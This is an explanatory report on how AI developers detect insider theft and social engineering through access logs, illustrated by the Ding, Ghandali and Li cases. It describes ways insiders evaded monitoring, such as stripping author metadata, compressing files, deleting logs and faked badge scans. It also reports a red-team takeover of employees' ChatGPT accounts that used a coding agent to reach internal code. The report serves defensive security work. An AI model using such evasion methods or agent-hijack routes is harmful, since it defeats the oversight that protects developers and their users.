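# Detecting Insider Threats and Social Engineering at AI Developers Through Access Monitoring

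## Who can reach an AI developer's secrets, and what the logs record

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, buildings or information, such as an employee, contractor or supplier. An insider threat is the risk that this access leads to harm, whether the insider intends it, is careless, or is controlled or deceived by someone else. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, hold files and know-how that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want, and many of their staff need some of that material every day. Security teams limit who can reach what and keep access logs, which record who used which resource, when, from where and what they did. Analysts search the logs for unusual access and watch for social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people into giving access, information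 or help.

### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Producing them takes computing power, data and years of research. RAND (2024), a nonprofit US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that period, but it estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

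Anyone who copies a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which is how the weights fit together, though RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that offers a model as an online service can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when the model runs on someone else's machines.

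Engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that a run can resume after a fault. A checkpoint from late in a run may be worth nearly as much as the finished model. The defender's main advantage is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Copying that much data is easier to notice, and most work with a model does not require anyone to copy the whole file.

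Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better, offer no such advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found them in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. According to the study, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method doesn't give the thief a working model immediately, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Some of the most valuable insights are also very short. Experts at the study's workshop said that an idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

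Code contains many of these insights in working form. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The repository's density may have put off some intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and in the workplace chat program Slack. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain the weights, and that it has restricted access to sensitive research.

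The last item on the list is business plans, including launch dates, contract terms and executives' travel schedules. A rival or a foreign government may want these even though they have nothing to do with how a model works.

### Four kinds of insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides insider threats into intentional and unintentional ones and adds categories for collusion with outsiders and for contractors. At an AI developer, it helps to sort insiders by how the harm comes about.

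A malicious insider deliberately takes or damages something for money, out of a grievance, or to help a new employer or a foreign state. In October 2026, for example, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

Careless insiders mean no harm but ignore or forget the rules. One might lose a USB stick containing sensitive files, or mistype an address and email a confidential document to a competitor.

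The deceived or hacked insider is an honest employee whose access someone else is using. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, described how researchers at the security start-up Hacktron took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one employee's coding agent to reach the company's internal code repository. They started from a bug in a public community forum, took less than 72 hours, and stopped without reading the source code.

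An impostor can get hired by passing a series of video interviews under another person's name, after which the company posts a laptop to the address the applicant gave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list planting job candidates as one of 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights. Remote work and AI have also made such deception a more pressing concern for the authorities. CISA revised its main guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, adding material on hybrid and remote work and on AI used to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

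CISA's definition also covers people who used to have access. The experts in the RAND study judged that even an amateur attacker could exploit former employees. Researchers who resign return their laptops and badges but can still reveal what they remember, and access logs don't record what they tell new colleagues.

An analyst can seldom tell from a single log entry which kind of insider is involved. In each of the four cases, the entry can show a valid account doing something it has permission to do. An industry comment in Security Magazine in September 2026 likewise noted that when someone signs in with legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. Analysts have to compare several records, and a single working day produces many of them.

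### The records of one working day

H. Peters, an invented researcher, works on making models answer faster. When she arrives and holds her badge to a reader, the building's system records the door, the badge number and the time. At her desk she signs in with a password and a small hardware key, and the sign-in log records her account, the laptop, the network address and whether the attempt succeeded. Failed attempts are useful too. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose institute maintains a collection of more than 3,000 insider cases, note that failed attempts can come from a person trying to reach material outside their job or posing as another user.

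These researchers also recommend comparing badge records with sign-ins. If someone signs in to Peters's account at an office desk on a day when her badge hasn't opened any doors, another person may be using her account. The same is true if someone connects remotely under her name while badge records show she is in the office. The comparison doesn't help with staff who always work from home.

Peters then downloads the latest version of her team's code. The repository's log records which project she copied and when. Once the copy is on her laptop, she can read any file in it without creating an entry on the server, so the log doesn't show which files she opened. Before lunch she searches the company's internal documents for notes on an earlier experiment. A well-configured document system records her search terms and the pages she opened, downloaded or printed.

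Peters next asks the internal AI assistant, a chatbot with access to company code and documents. Her requests can be harder to trace here because the assistant may fetch documents under its own account. The document system then logs the assistant's name, and only the conversation log connects the request to Peters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools may also show users restricted information they are not authorised to open directly.

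In the afternoon she starts a test on the compute cluster, the large group of specialised processors on which the company trains and runs its models. The cluster's scheduling program records her account, the version of the code, the number of processors and the data the job loads. Her test needs a checkpoint, so the weight storage system also logs the file name, the amount of data and its destination. On an ordinary day the weights go from storage to the cluster without passing through her laptop.

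Some actions leave no trace on the network, such as copying a local file to a USB stick or trying to gain administrator rights on a laptop. Gardner and colleagues therefore distinguish network monitoring from monitoring of the individual machine, which requires software on the laptop. Neither would detect someone photographing the screen with a phone.

By the time Peters goes home, the records of her day are spread over eight or more systems, some of which may list her under different account names. Security teams collect these records in a central database, usually with a security information and event management product, and link the accounts that belong to one person. Storing and searching everything is expensive. Carnegie Mellon advises working out which assets matter most, then collecting the logs relevant to them.

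The table shows one invented entry from the weight storage system, made later the same day.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday 12 November 2026, 21:52 | Local time, well after Peters went home |
| Account | hpeters | The account in use, which is no proof of who was typing |
| Sign-in method | Password and hardware key | Someone had the key, or took over a session that was already open |
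| Device | LT-20417 | The company laptop assigned to Peters |
| Connection | Remote, through the company's private network | Consistent with work from home |
| Resource | Training run 88, checkpoint 140,000 | Weights saved partway through training |
| Action | Read | The account copied data and changed nothing |
| Volume | 640 gigabytes | Far more than a laptop user would normally need |
| Destination | Temporary workspace on the cluster | The copy is still inside the company's network |
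| Job number | None | Nothing links the copy to approved work |
| Result | Allowed | The account had permission |

The result is "allowed" because Peters's project requires access to the weight store. Insiders mostly act within their permissions, so a search for refused requests would miss most of what they do. Least privilege, the practice of giving each person only the access their present task needs, makes the secrets safer and the logs more useful, because an analyst has fewer innocent entries to work through when fewer people are allowed to read a checkpoint.

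### Fixed rules and baselines

An alert is a notice to a human analyst that some activity broke a rule or departed from a baseline. Rules are the simpler method. Someone writes a condition in advance, and software checks every new log entry against it. For example, a rule might raise an alert when any account reads more than 100 gigabytes from the weight store without a job number, as in the entry above.

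A baseline is the normal pattern of access for a person, team or resource, which software calculates from past logs. Suppose Peters read about 20 gigabytes a day over the previous three months, in office hours, from two other training runs. The new entry differs from her baseline in volume, timing and choice of file, and the software may raise an alert on the combination even if no single difference would have been enough. Gardner and colleagues recommend baselines for individuals, roles, departments and the whole organisation. The wider baselines help explain departures from the narrower ones. If her entire team began reading run 88 on Monday, the likely cause is a new project.

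Rules are easy to explain, and anyone can test them. But they can generate false alarms, miss context and fail to adapt, according to *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) by INSA, a US association of intelligence and security organisations. An insider who learns the limit can also stay under it, for example by transferring 90 gigabytes a night.

Baselines can expose behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, but they can also raise false alarms and miss thefts. A change of project or a looming deadline can make ordinary work look like theft. A person who copies a little every day from the first week makes the copying part of the baseline. An impostor has no honest period to compare with, although the analyst can use the habits of colleagues in the same role. Baselines probably work best against a hijacked account, because an intruder rarely knows the owner's routine.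 RAND grades protection in five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this kind of behaviour monitoring among the measures for the third level, which is designed to stop insiders and organised criminals.

The two methods share measures of success. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that point to real harm. Harmful access is so rare that almost every alert can be false even when the false-positive rate is very low. Teams reduce false alerts by adjusting the alert rules and, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers advise, the systems that supply the data.

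### From alert to investigation

The analyst who opens the alert about Peters first looks for an ordinary explanation. Perhaps Peters forgot to enter the job number for a test that the cluster's records show starting two minutes after the copy, or her manager assigned her to run 88 that afternoon. Most alerts should end here, with a short note and possibly a correction to the rule.

If no explanation turns up, the analyst has to find out whether Peters was using the account herself. The sign-in log may show a second session from an unfamiliar address. Calling her known phone number could settle the question, but it would also warn her if she were the culprit. If someone hijacked the account, the team immediately ends the session and replaces the credentials. If the team suspects Peters, the choice is harder, because confronting her early may lead her to delete evidence, while watching her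 quietly leaves her access open. The 640 gigabytes are still on the cluster, so the team can block any transfer out of the network while it decides.

Beyond this point, the security team should share the decision with other departments. In January 2026, CISA advised organisations to form groups of security, legal, human resources and operations staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. Such a group can preserve the logs, copy the laptop's disk, suspend access, interview the employee or go to the police. INSA insists that a human analyst interpret the output of any automated system before the organisation acts on it, since a mistaken accusation can cause reputational and legal trouble.

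Many investigations begin without an alert. Gardner and colleagues report that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving, and they advise human resources staff to tell analysts about every resignation so that they can review at least the previous 90 days of the employee's activity. This review is possible only if the company has kept the logs that long.

Colleagues can also notice warning signs. CISA's *Detecting and Identifying Insider Threats* describes an organisation's own staff as invaluable for noticing worrying behaviour, and adds that malicious acts are rarely spontaneous, which leaves time for someone to notice, though detection can be slow. In one of the Carnegie Mellon cases, a systems administrator at a company that managed prescription benefits feared for her job and planted code that would have wiped more than 70 servers. Another administrator found the code while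 investigating a system error, 14 months after she had written it.

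## Google: the conviction of Linwei Ding and a second case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a private account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google found the uploads at the end of December 2023, a few days after he gave notice. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August 2026, and in September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing.

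Because the case went to trial, many details that a company would normally keep private are now public, including the dates of the uploads and the steps Google's investigators took. Most of the dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced an earlier, narrower set of charges.

### What Google recorded

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. He worked on the efficiency of graphics processors, a type of chip that companies use to train AI models. He needed internal documents on Google's chips, its machines and the programs that join thousands of chips into one computer, so he had permission to open the kind of material he later copied. All seven categories of trade secrets in the case concern the equipment and software on which Google trains and runs its models, not model weights.

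Prosecutors described extensive monitoring at Google. The company logged what employees did on its network, including file transfers to storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving a network, monitored certain transfers. Cameras covered most building entrances. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked a central database of badge scans and sign-in records. If an employee's badge scan and sign-in came from conflicting locations, the security team would receive an "Impossible Location Signal". Google also told staff to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to certain countries, including China.

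This description needs some caution because prosecutors had to show that Google's security measures were reasonable. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes such measures to keep it secret, and the defence attacked Google's at the trial.

### A year of uploads

Ding first uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of the original documents into new files and uploaded those instead. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, reported a Google security manager's testimony that this removed information identifying Google as the author. Software that looks for such information will miss files that lack it.

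Google's investigators later found the uploads in the history of Ding's network activity, but nobody at the company seems to have questioned them at the time. Prosecutors wrote that his method helped him evade "immediate detection". It apparently kept an alert from going off.

Estimates of how much he took rose as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the figure at more than 500 files, and the 2025 charges raised it to more than 1,000. The government's final count was 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, and it treated 105 of the documents as containing trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. That averages fewer than four documents a day over the period. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time, would probably not have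 stopped him, because documents are tiny compared with the model weights that such caps protect.

Ding was also looking for other work. In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and company stock. Ding spent almost five months in China, from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company. Google's travel restrictions should have applied to his stay in China, but prosecutors did not state whether he reported the trip or whether Google limited his access during it.

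At the trial, prosecutors matched the uploads to Ding's business activities. In closing arguments, they argued that he uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). An analyst at Google could hardly have seen that pattern in 2022, because the company had a record of the uploads but presumably not of the investors' questions.

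### December 2023

On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing. Five days later he circulated a company document that described experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". On about 2 December, while in China, he uploaded more files from Google's network to a different personal account.

Google detected this upload within six days. Prosecutors did not explain why Google noticed it after missing a year of earlier uploads. The connection from China may have contributed, or Ding may have copied the files differently.

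On 8 December a Google investigator questioned Ding, who said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted all non-public material from his job. This was false, since the earlier files were still in his first account. Google did not suspend his network access until three weeks later. The U.S. Department of Justice mentions no search of his past activity in those weeks, so either nobody ran one or it missed the uploads.

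On the day he signed the statement, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his Google building. The employee had also scanned it on 4 and 6 December. Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the helper as one of his former interns.

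These false entries went into one of the two records that Google's location check compares. In principle, they should have made Ding easier to catch, because a badge scan in California would conflict with a sign-in from China on the same day. Prosecutors did not say that the check ever flagged such a conflict. It may have had nothing to compare, since the upload came two days before the first scan and the charges list no sign-ins on the days of the scans. Only the camera footage showed who was holding the badge.

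Less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he had signed the statement, Ding downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Google's monitoring of its own network and laptops would not have covered this download, because the account and the computer were both private. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He emailed his resignation on 26 December and gave 5 January as his last day.

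Around 29 December, Google learned of the presentation in Beijing. It suspended Ding's access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network activity logs, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched the entrance footage and spoke to the colleague, who told them about Ding's request. Google collected his laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and a week later used a second warrant to obtain the contents of both cloud accounts. Agents arrested him in March.

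The time Google took to act differed greatly from one event to another.

| Event | Record available to Google | When Google acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upload, 21 May 2022 | History of network activity | About 29 December 2023 | 19 months |
| Last upload to the first account, 2 May 2023 | History of network activity | About 29 December 2023 | Almost 8 months |
| Investor presentation, 24 November 2023 | None of its own | About 29 December 2023 | 5 weeks |
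| Upload to the second account, about 2 December 2023 | Network log | By 8 December 2023 | 6 days at most |
| Badge scans by a colleague, 4 to 8 December 2023 | Badge log and camera footage | About 29 December 2023 | 21 to 25 days |

### The defence and the verdict

Ding's lawyers argued mainly that the documents he copied were not trade secrets. "You can be a bad employee," defence lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury in her opening statement, but she said this was not a crime. She compared the documents to one piece of a complex puzzle. She also argued that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents and that its value came from the billions of dollars the company had spent building it (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). A technical expert for the defence testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology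 from the documents. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

The defence also pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. This is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' claim that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The jury had to decide only whether Google's protective measures as a whole were reasonable, not how tightly it restricted access. But with so many permitted readers, a log entry showing that one of them opened a document is almost useless to a security team as a warning.

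The defense also attacked Google's labels. Some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked a cartoon as confidential. Grant Fondo, another of Ding's lawyers, told jurors that no one seemed to know what the labelling system was. Software that uses inconsistent labels to decide which transfers to stop will miss secret files and hold up harmless ones.

Finally, Ding's lawyers argued that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, and that the government was asking the jury to guess what he would have done. The jurors took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. Some of them said afterwards that they had based the verdict on the kind of information he took and how he took it (Miller, 2026, *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*). His method involved concealment that had kept him from being caught in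 2022.

The espionage counts failed because of timing. Ding had finished the uploads by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria found it "very hard" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*). Prosecutors pointed to the download of December 2023, when Ding's plans were clearer, but the judge doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen to another device could count as a new theft.

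In August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) summarises the ruling, in which the judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should not reassure Google's security team much, since even a feeble theft by one employee went unnoticed for 19 months.

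Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria imposed a prison sentence of one day less than a year, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

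### Three engineers and a trip to Iran

Before it investigated Ding, Google dealt with another suspected theft. In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali for conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. The details below are allegations from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, and all three defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

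Both sisters worked at Google before moving to another technology company, and Khosravi worked at a third. The secrets concern processor security and cryptography, among other technologies. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent hundreds of Google's files to an outside communications platform, into channels labeled with the first names of the three accused, and her sister allegedly sent many files there too. Prosecutors say the accused then copied Google's secrets to personal devices and to work devices at the other two companies.

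Google's internal security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. The announcement gives no dates for the transfers, so the time to detection is unclear. It also does not mention whether the systems detected anything about her sister. Google responded more firmly than it did four months later with Ding, who kept his access after a similar discovery. In both cases, the company obtained a signed statement. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly signed one claiming she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside Google.

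She and her husband then allegedly searched the web for how to delete communications and how long a phone company keeps messages. Prosecutors allege that over the following months the couple continued to open Google's secrets on their own devices and photographed hundreds of screens showing material from Google and Khosravi's employer. On the night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work computer. Someone opened those pictures in Iran on a personal device associated with her. The charges do not include economic espionage.

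If the allegations are true, Google's monitoring worked but came too late to contain the loss. Revoking an account stops further copying from the company's network but does not affect files already on a personal phone or laptop. For the photographed screens, the log at Khosravi's employer could at most record that he had opened documents he was entitled to read.

### Keeping logs and reviewing them

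Google had a record of Ding's first upload in May 2022 but did not use it until the end of 2023, when news from outside the network about his conference talk gave someone a reason to look. If Ding had not presented his company in public, he might well have left on 5 January and boarded his flight two days later with the uploads still undiscovered.

To review Ding's uploads as they happened, Google would have needed a better way to choose which transfers to examine. Suppose that 1 percent of the 160,000 people who could open many of the documents sent a file to a personal account in a given week. Analysts would have 1,600 transfers to judge, nearly all of them innocent, and Ding's files had lost the markings that might have made them stand out.

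The failure on 8 December is harder to excuse. By then Google knew that a particular employee had sent files to a personal account, and it needed only to search his network history for earlier uploads. Instead, it seems to have relied on his word. A search that day could have revealed the uploads three weeks sooner, before he moved the files to his own computer. However, he already had copies in the cloud and could have downloaded them from any device.

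Such a search also has to go back far enough. The 90-day minimum that the Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend suits insiders who copy files shortly before they leave, as xAI alleges one of its engineers did. A review of the 90 days before Ding's resignation email would have started on 27 September 2023. It would have found the upload of 2 December, which Google already knew about, but missed the entire series that had ended in May.

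## xAI: an engineer accused of copying files before leaving

Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. He planned to join OpenAI. xAI found the transfer in its logs on 11 August, after he had left, and sued him on 28 August. Li is accused of copying files shortly before leaving, when companies expect theft, whereas Ding did most of his copying long before he left Google. The claims against Li remain allegations, and most of the details below come from xAI's *Complaint* (2025).

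### The last week of July

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train xAI's language model, Grok, and had access to components across the company's entire technology. Least privilege does little to restrict the access of someone whose job covers that much.

xAI paid its staff partly in shares and helped them to sell some. Li sold more than $4.7 million worth in June 2025 and received the money on 23 July. He then persuaded the company to arrange a second sale, for $2.2 million, and xAI says it agreed because it wanted to keep him. The second payment arrived on 25 July, the day of the alleged copying.

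According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. Renaming can get files past a rule that looks for particular file names. Compression makes a transfer smaller and can hide the contents from software that scans for confidential text. Deleting a laptop's logs doesn't remove any copies that security software has already sent to a central server, which may be why xAI still had records to review. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI alleged at a September hearing that he had stolen the "entire code base".

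The two companies disagree about the timing of the job offer. xAI says Li had accepted it before he resigned, with a start date of 19 August. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, OpenAI says it made the offer on 28 July, the day he resigned, and that he accepted by 1 August. If OpenAI is right, Li had no formal offer when he allegedly copied the files, though he was already in touch with its recruiter. xAI emphasized a link to online storage that the recruiter allegedly sent him the day before the copying. OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the link led to paperwork on matters such as pay and benefits.

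| Date in 2025 | Event, according to xAI | What xAI had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Li receives $4.7 million for shares | It had arranged the sale |
| 25 July | Li receives another $2.2 million and copies the files | The second sale, and security logs |
| 28 July | Li resigns | His notice |
| 1 August | Li works his last day and certifies that he has returned everything | The signed certificate |
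| 11 August | xAI finds the transfer and writes to Li | The security logs |
| 19 August | Li's planned first day at OpenAI | His admissions of 14 and 15 August |

### Seventeen days to find the transfer

xAI says it discovered the copying during a "routine review" of logs from software designed to detect and prevent data exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a company. The software did not prevent this transfer. xAI did not say whether it raised an alert on 25 July or how often analysts read the logs. The word "routine" suggests that Li's resignation did not prompt the review, which took place ten days after his last day at work.

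xAI gave a reason for not looking sooner. It argued that Li's signed certificate led it to let him go "without any further investigation". Google also relied on a signed statement after it first questioned Ding. Such a document helps a company in court, because a false one is further evidence of deceit, but it can't reveal a theft, since a thief will sign it too. A search of the logs on 28 July could have found the transfer when it was three days old and Li still worked at xAI.

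The discovery at least came before he was due to start at OpenAI. xAI sent him a letter the same day demanding the files, and after receiving it he changed the password of the account that held them. Confronting a suspect early risks this kind of response, and xAI could not lock an account it didn't own.

Li met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August with his criminal defence lawyer present. xAI says he admitted, in person and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken files and tried to hide it. On 18 August he agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts, but the passwords he supplied did not include the new one. His lawyer said Li did not remember it. xAI also found accounts he had not mentioned, including some where he had uploaded company material.

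### The court orders and the criminal investigation

On 2 September Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that protects one side while a case begins. Li's lawyer had conceded that she would issue one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days, supply the passwords and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. It also barred him from any work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew its offer.

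By then the FBI was also investigating Li. According to his court filings, agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and took three phones, several computers and a flash drive. His lawyers argued that the list xAI wanted would amount to a confession, and he invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. On 9 September Judge Lin ruled that Li must attend questioning under oath but could refuse individual questions on that ground. Li has therefore given no full public account of what happened, and the admissions are known only from xAI's description.

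Lin scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting order for 2 December 2025. Since then, the press has mostly covered a separate suit that xAI brought against OpenAI. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of criminal charges against Li, or of a judgment or settlement in his own case.

xAI has twice lost the suit against OpenAI. In February 2026 Lin found that the evidence might point to theft by former employees but not by their new employer (Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026)). xAI revised its claims, and on 15 June she dismissed them again, because the company had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A recruiter may ask what a candidate has worked on. Ruling otherwise, Lin wrote, could expose employers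 to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", a line quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Even with a stronger claim, xAI would have struggled to prove that a rival had used its files. Beck Reed Riden contrasts AI with simpler products, where a copied bug or a suspiciously quick launch can reveal theft. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a judge relied on an expert's opinion that nobody could have developed the rival's technology independently in ten weeks. Leading AI companies release new capabilities constantly, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of copying. Outsiders also can't see what went into a model, so the record of the original copying may be the best evidence the owner gets.

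### The CERT studies

Monitoring employees who are about to leave owes much to CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers analysed hundreds of insider crimes in the United States and studied the thefts of intellectual property in more detail. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) presents a first model of how such thefts unfold, based on 35 cases. CERT later extended the detailed analysis to 48 cases. By 2011 its database held more than 550 insider crimes, over 80 of which involved stolen intellectual property.

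Dawn Cappelli, one of the researchers, told the technology site Silicon UK that most of these thieves took the information within 30 days of resigning. They were typically scientists, programmers and engineers who took what they had been working on, though about 29 percent were salespeople who took customer information. They usually acted at work, during normal hours, using their authorized access. In CERT's sample, 28 percent of the thefts involved a remote connection to the network.

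A separate report co-written by Harley Stock of Incident Management Group gave similar figures. More than half of the thieves acted within 30 days of leaving, and about 65 percent had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

These findings explain why many ordinary alerts miss an employee who steals files before leaving. An engineer who copies her own project from her own account at three in the afternoon may match her usual timing, location and choice of files. The volume and destination may still look odd, but neither is rare enough to stand out in a company where people move large files all day. Analysts who know she is about to leave have a reason to examine transfers that would otherwise pass as work.

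CERT's samples, however, include only thefts that someone discovered. Companies look hardest at people who leave, and a former employee who joins a rival attracts suspicion, so thieves who leave are probably overrepresented. The finding that most known thieves act close to resignation may not hold for all thieves.

### What a departure review involves

A resignation notice is the simplest event to act on, but it comes late. If xAI's dates are right, the copying was already over by 28 July, so closer monitoring of Li from that date would have missed it. A review prompted by a resignation therefore has to cover the employee's activity before the notice.

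An offer from a rival is an earlier and stronger warning, but the employer often learns of it late. Employers can ask people who resign where they are going, and can notice when several colleagues leave for the same company. xAI alleged that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. After the first few left, xAI had good reason to review the rest of the group.

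A large stock sale can be an even earlier warning sign. xAI knew about Li's sales because it had arranged them, and if the payment of 23 July had prompted closer monitoring, that monitoring would have begun two days before the alleged copying. But most people who sell shares are not about to steal anything, and may be selling to buy a house or diversify their savings. When a developer lets its whole staff sell at once, a sale doesn't help single anyone out. Sales are more useful for deciding which existing alerts to read first than as alerts in themselves.

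Cappelli advised checking what the person had put on removable media and sent by email in the 30 days before resigning. Either that window or the 90-day minimum from Gardner and colleagues would have covered Li's alleged upload. At an AI developer, the search should also cover personal cloud accounts, downloads of whole code repositories, reads from the weight store and large compressed files. Another former xAI engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied code with AirDrop, which sends files directly from one Apple device to another, so only software on the laptop could have recorded the transfer. Missing history on a laptop also needs an explanation, since few people have an innocent reason to delete system logs in the week they resign.

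The company then has to decide when access ends. This should happen no later than the last working day, when the company should also close any open sessions and change any passwords the person shared with colleagues. Some employers use garden leave, where the person stays on the payroll but stops working. The company can then close accounts as soon as someone gives notice, but it loses a proper handover. Garden leave would not have stopped Li if he copied the files before resigning, and staff who expect to lose access the day they give notice have a reason to copy files earlier. As a compromise, a company can immediately remove access to model weights and unrelated code, and leave only the access needed for the handover.

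### Honest leavers and thieves who stay

Most people who resign are simply changing jobs. CERT's figures do not contradict this, because they give the share of thieves who were leaving their jobs. The share of departing employees who steal is much harder to find. BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (2022) reports that DTEX, a company that sells insider-threat software, put it at 12 percent after looking at hundreds of its own investigations. That is probably too high for a typical workplace, since companies tend to investigate people they already suspect, and DTEX has a commercial interest in a high number.

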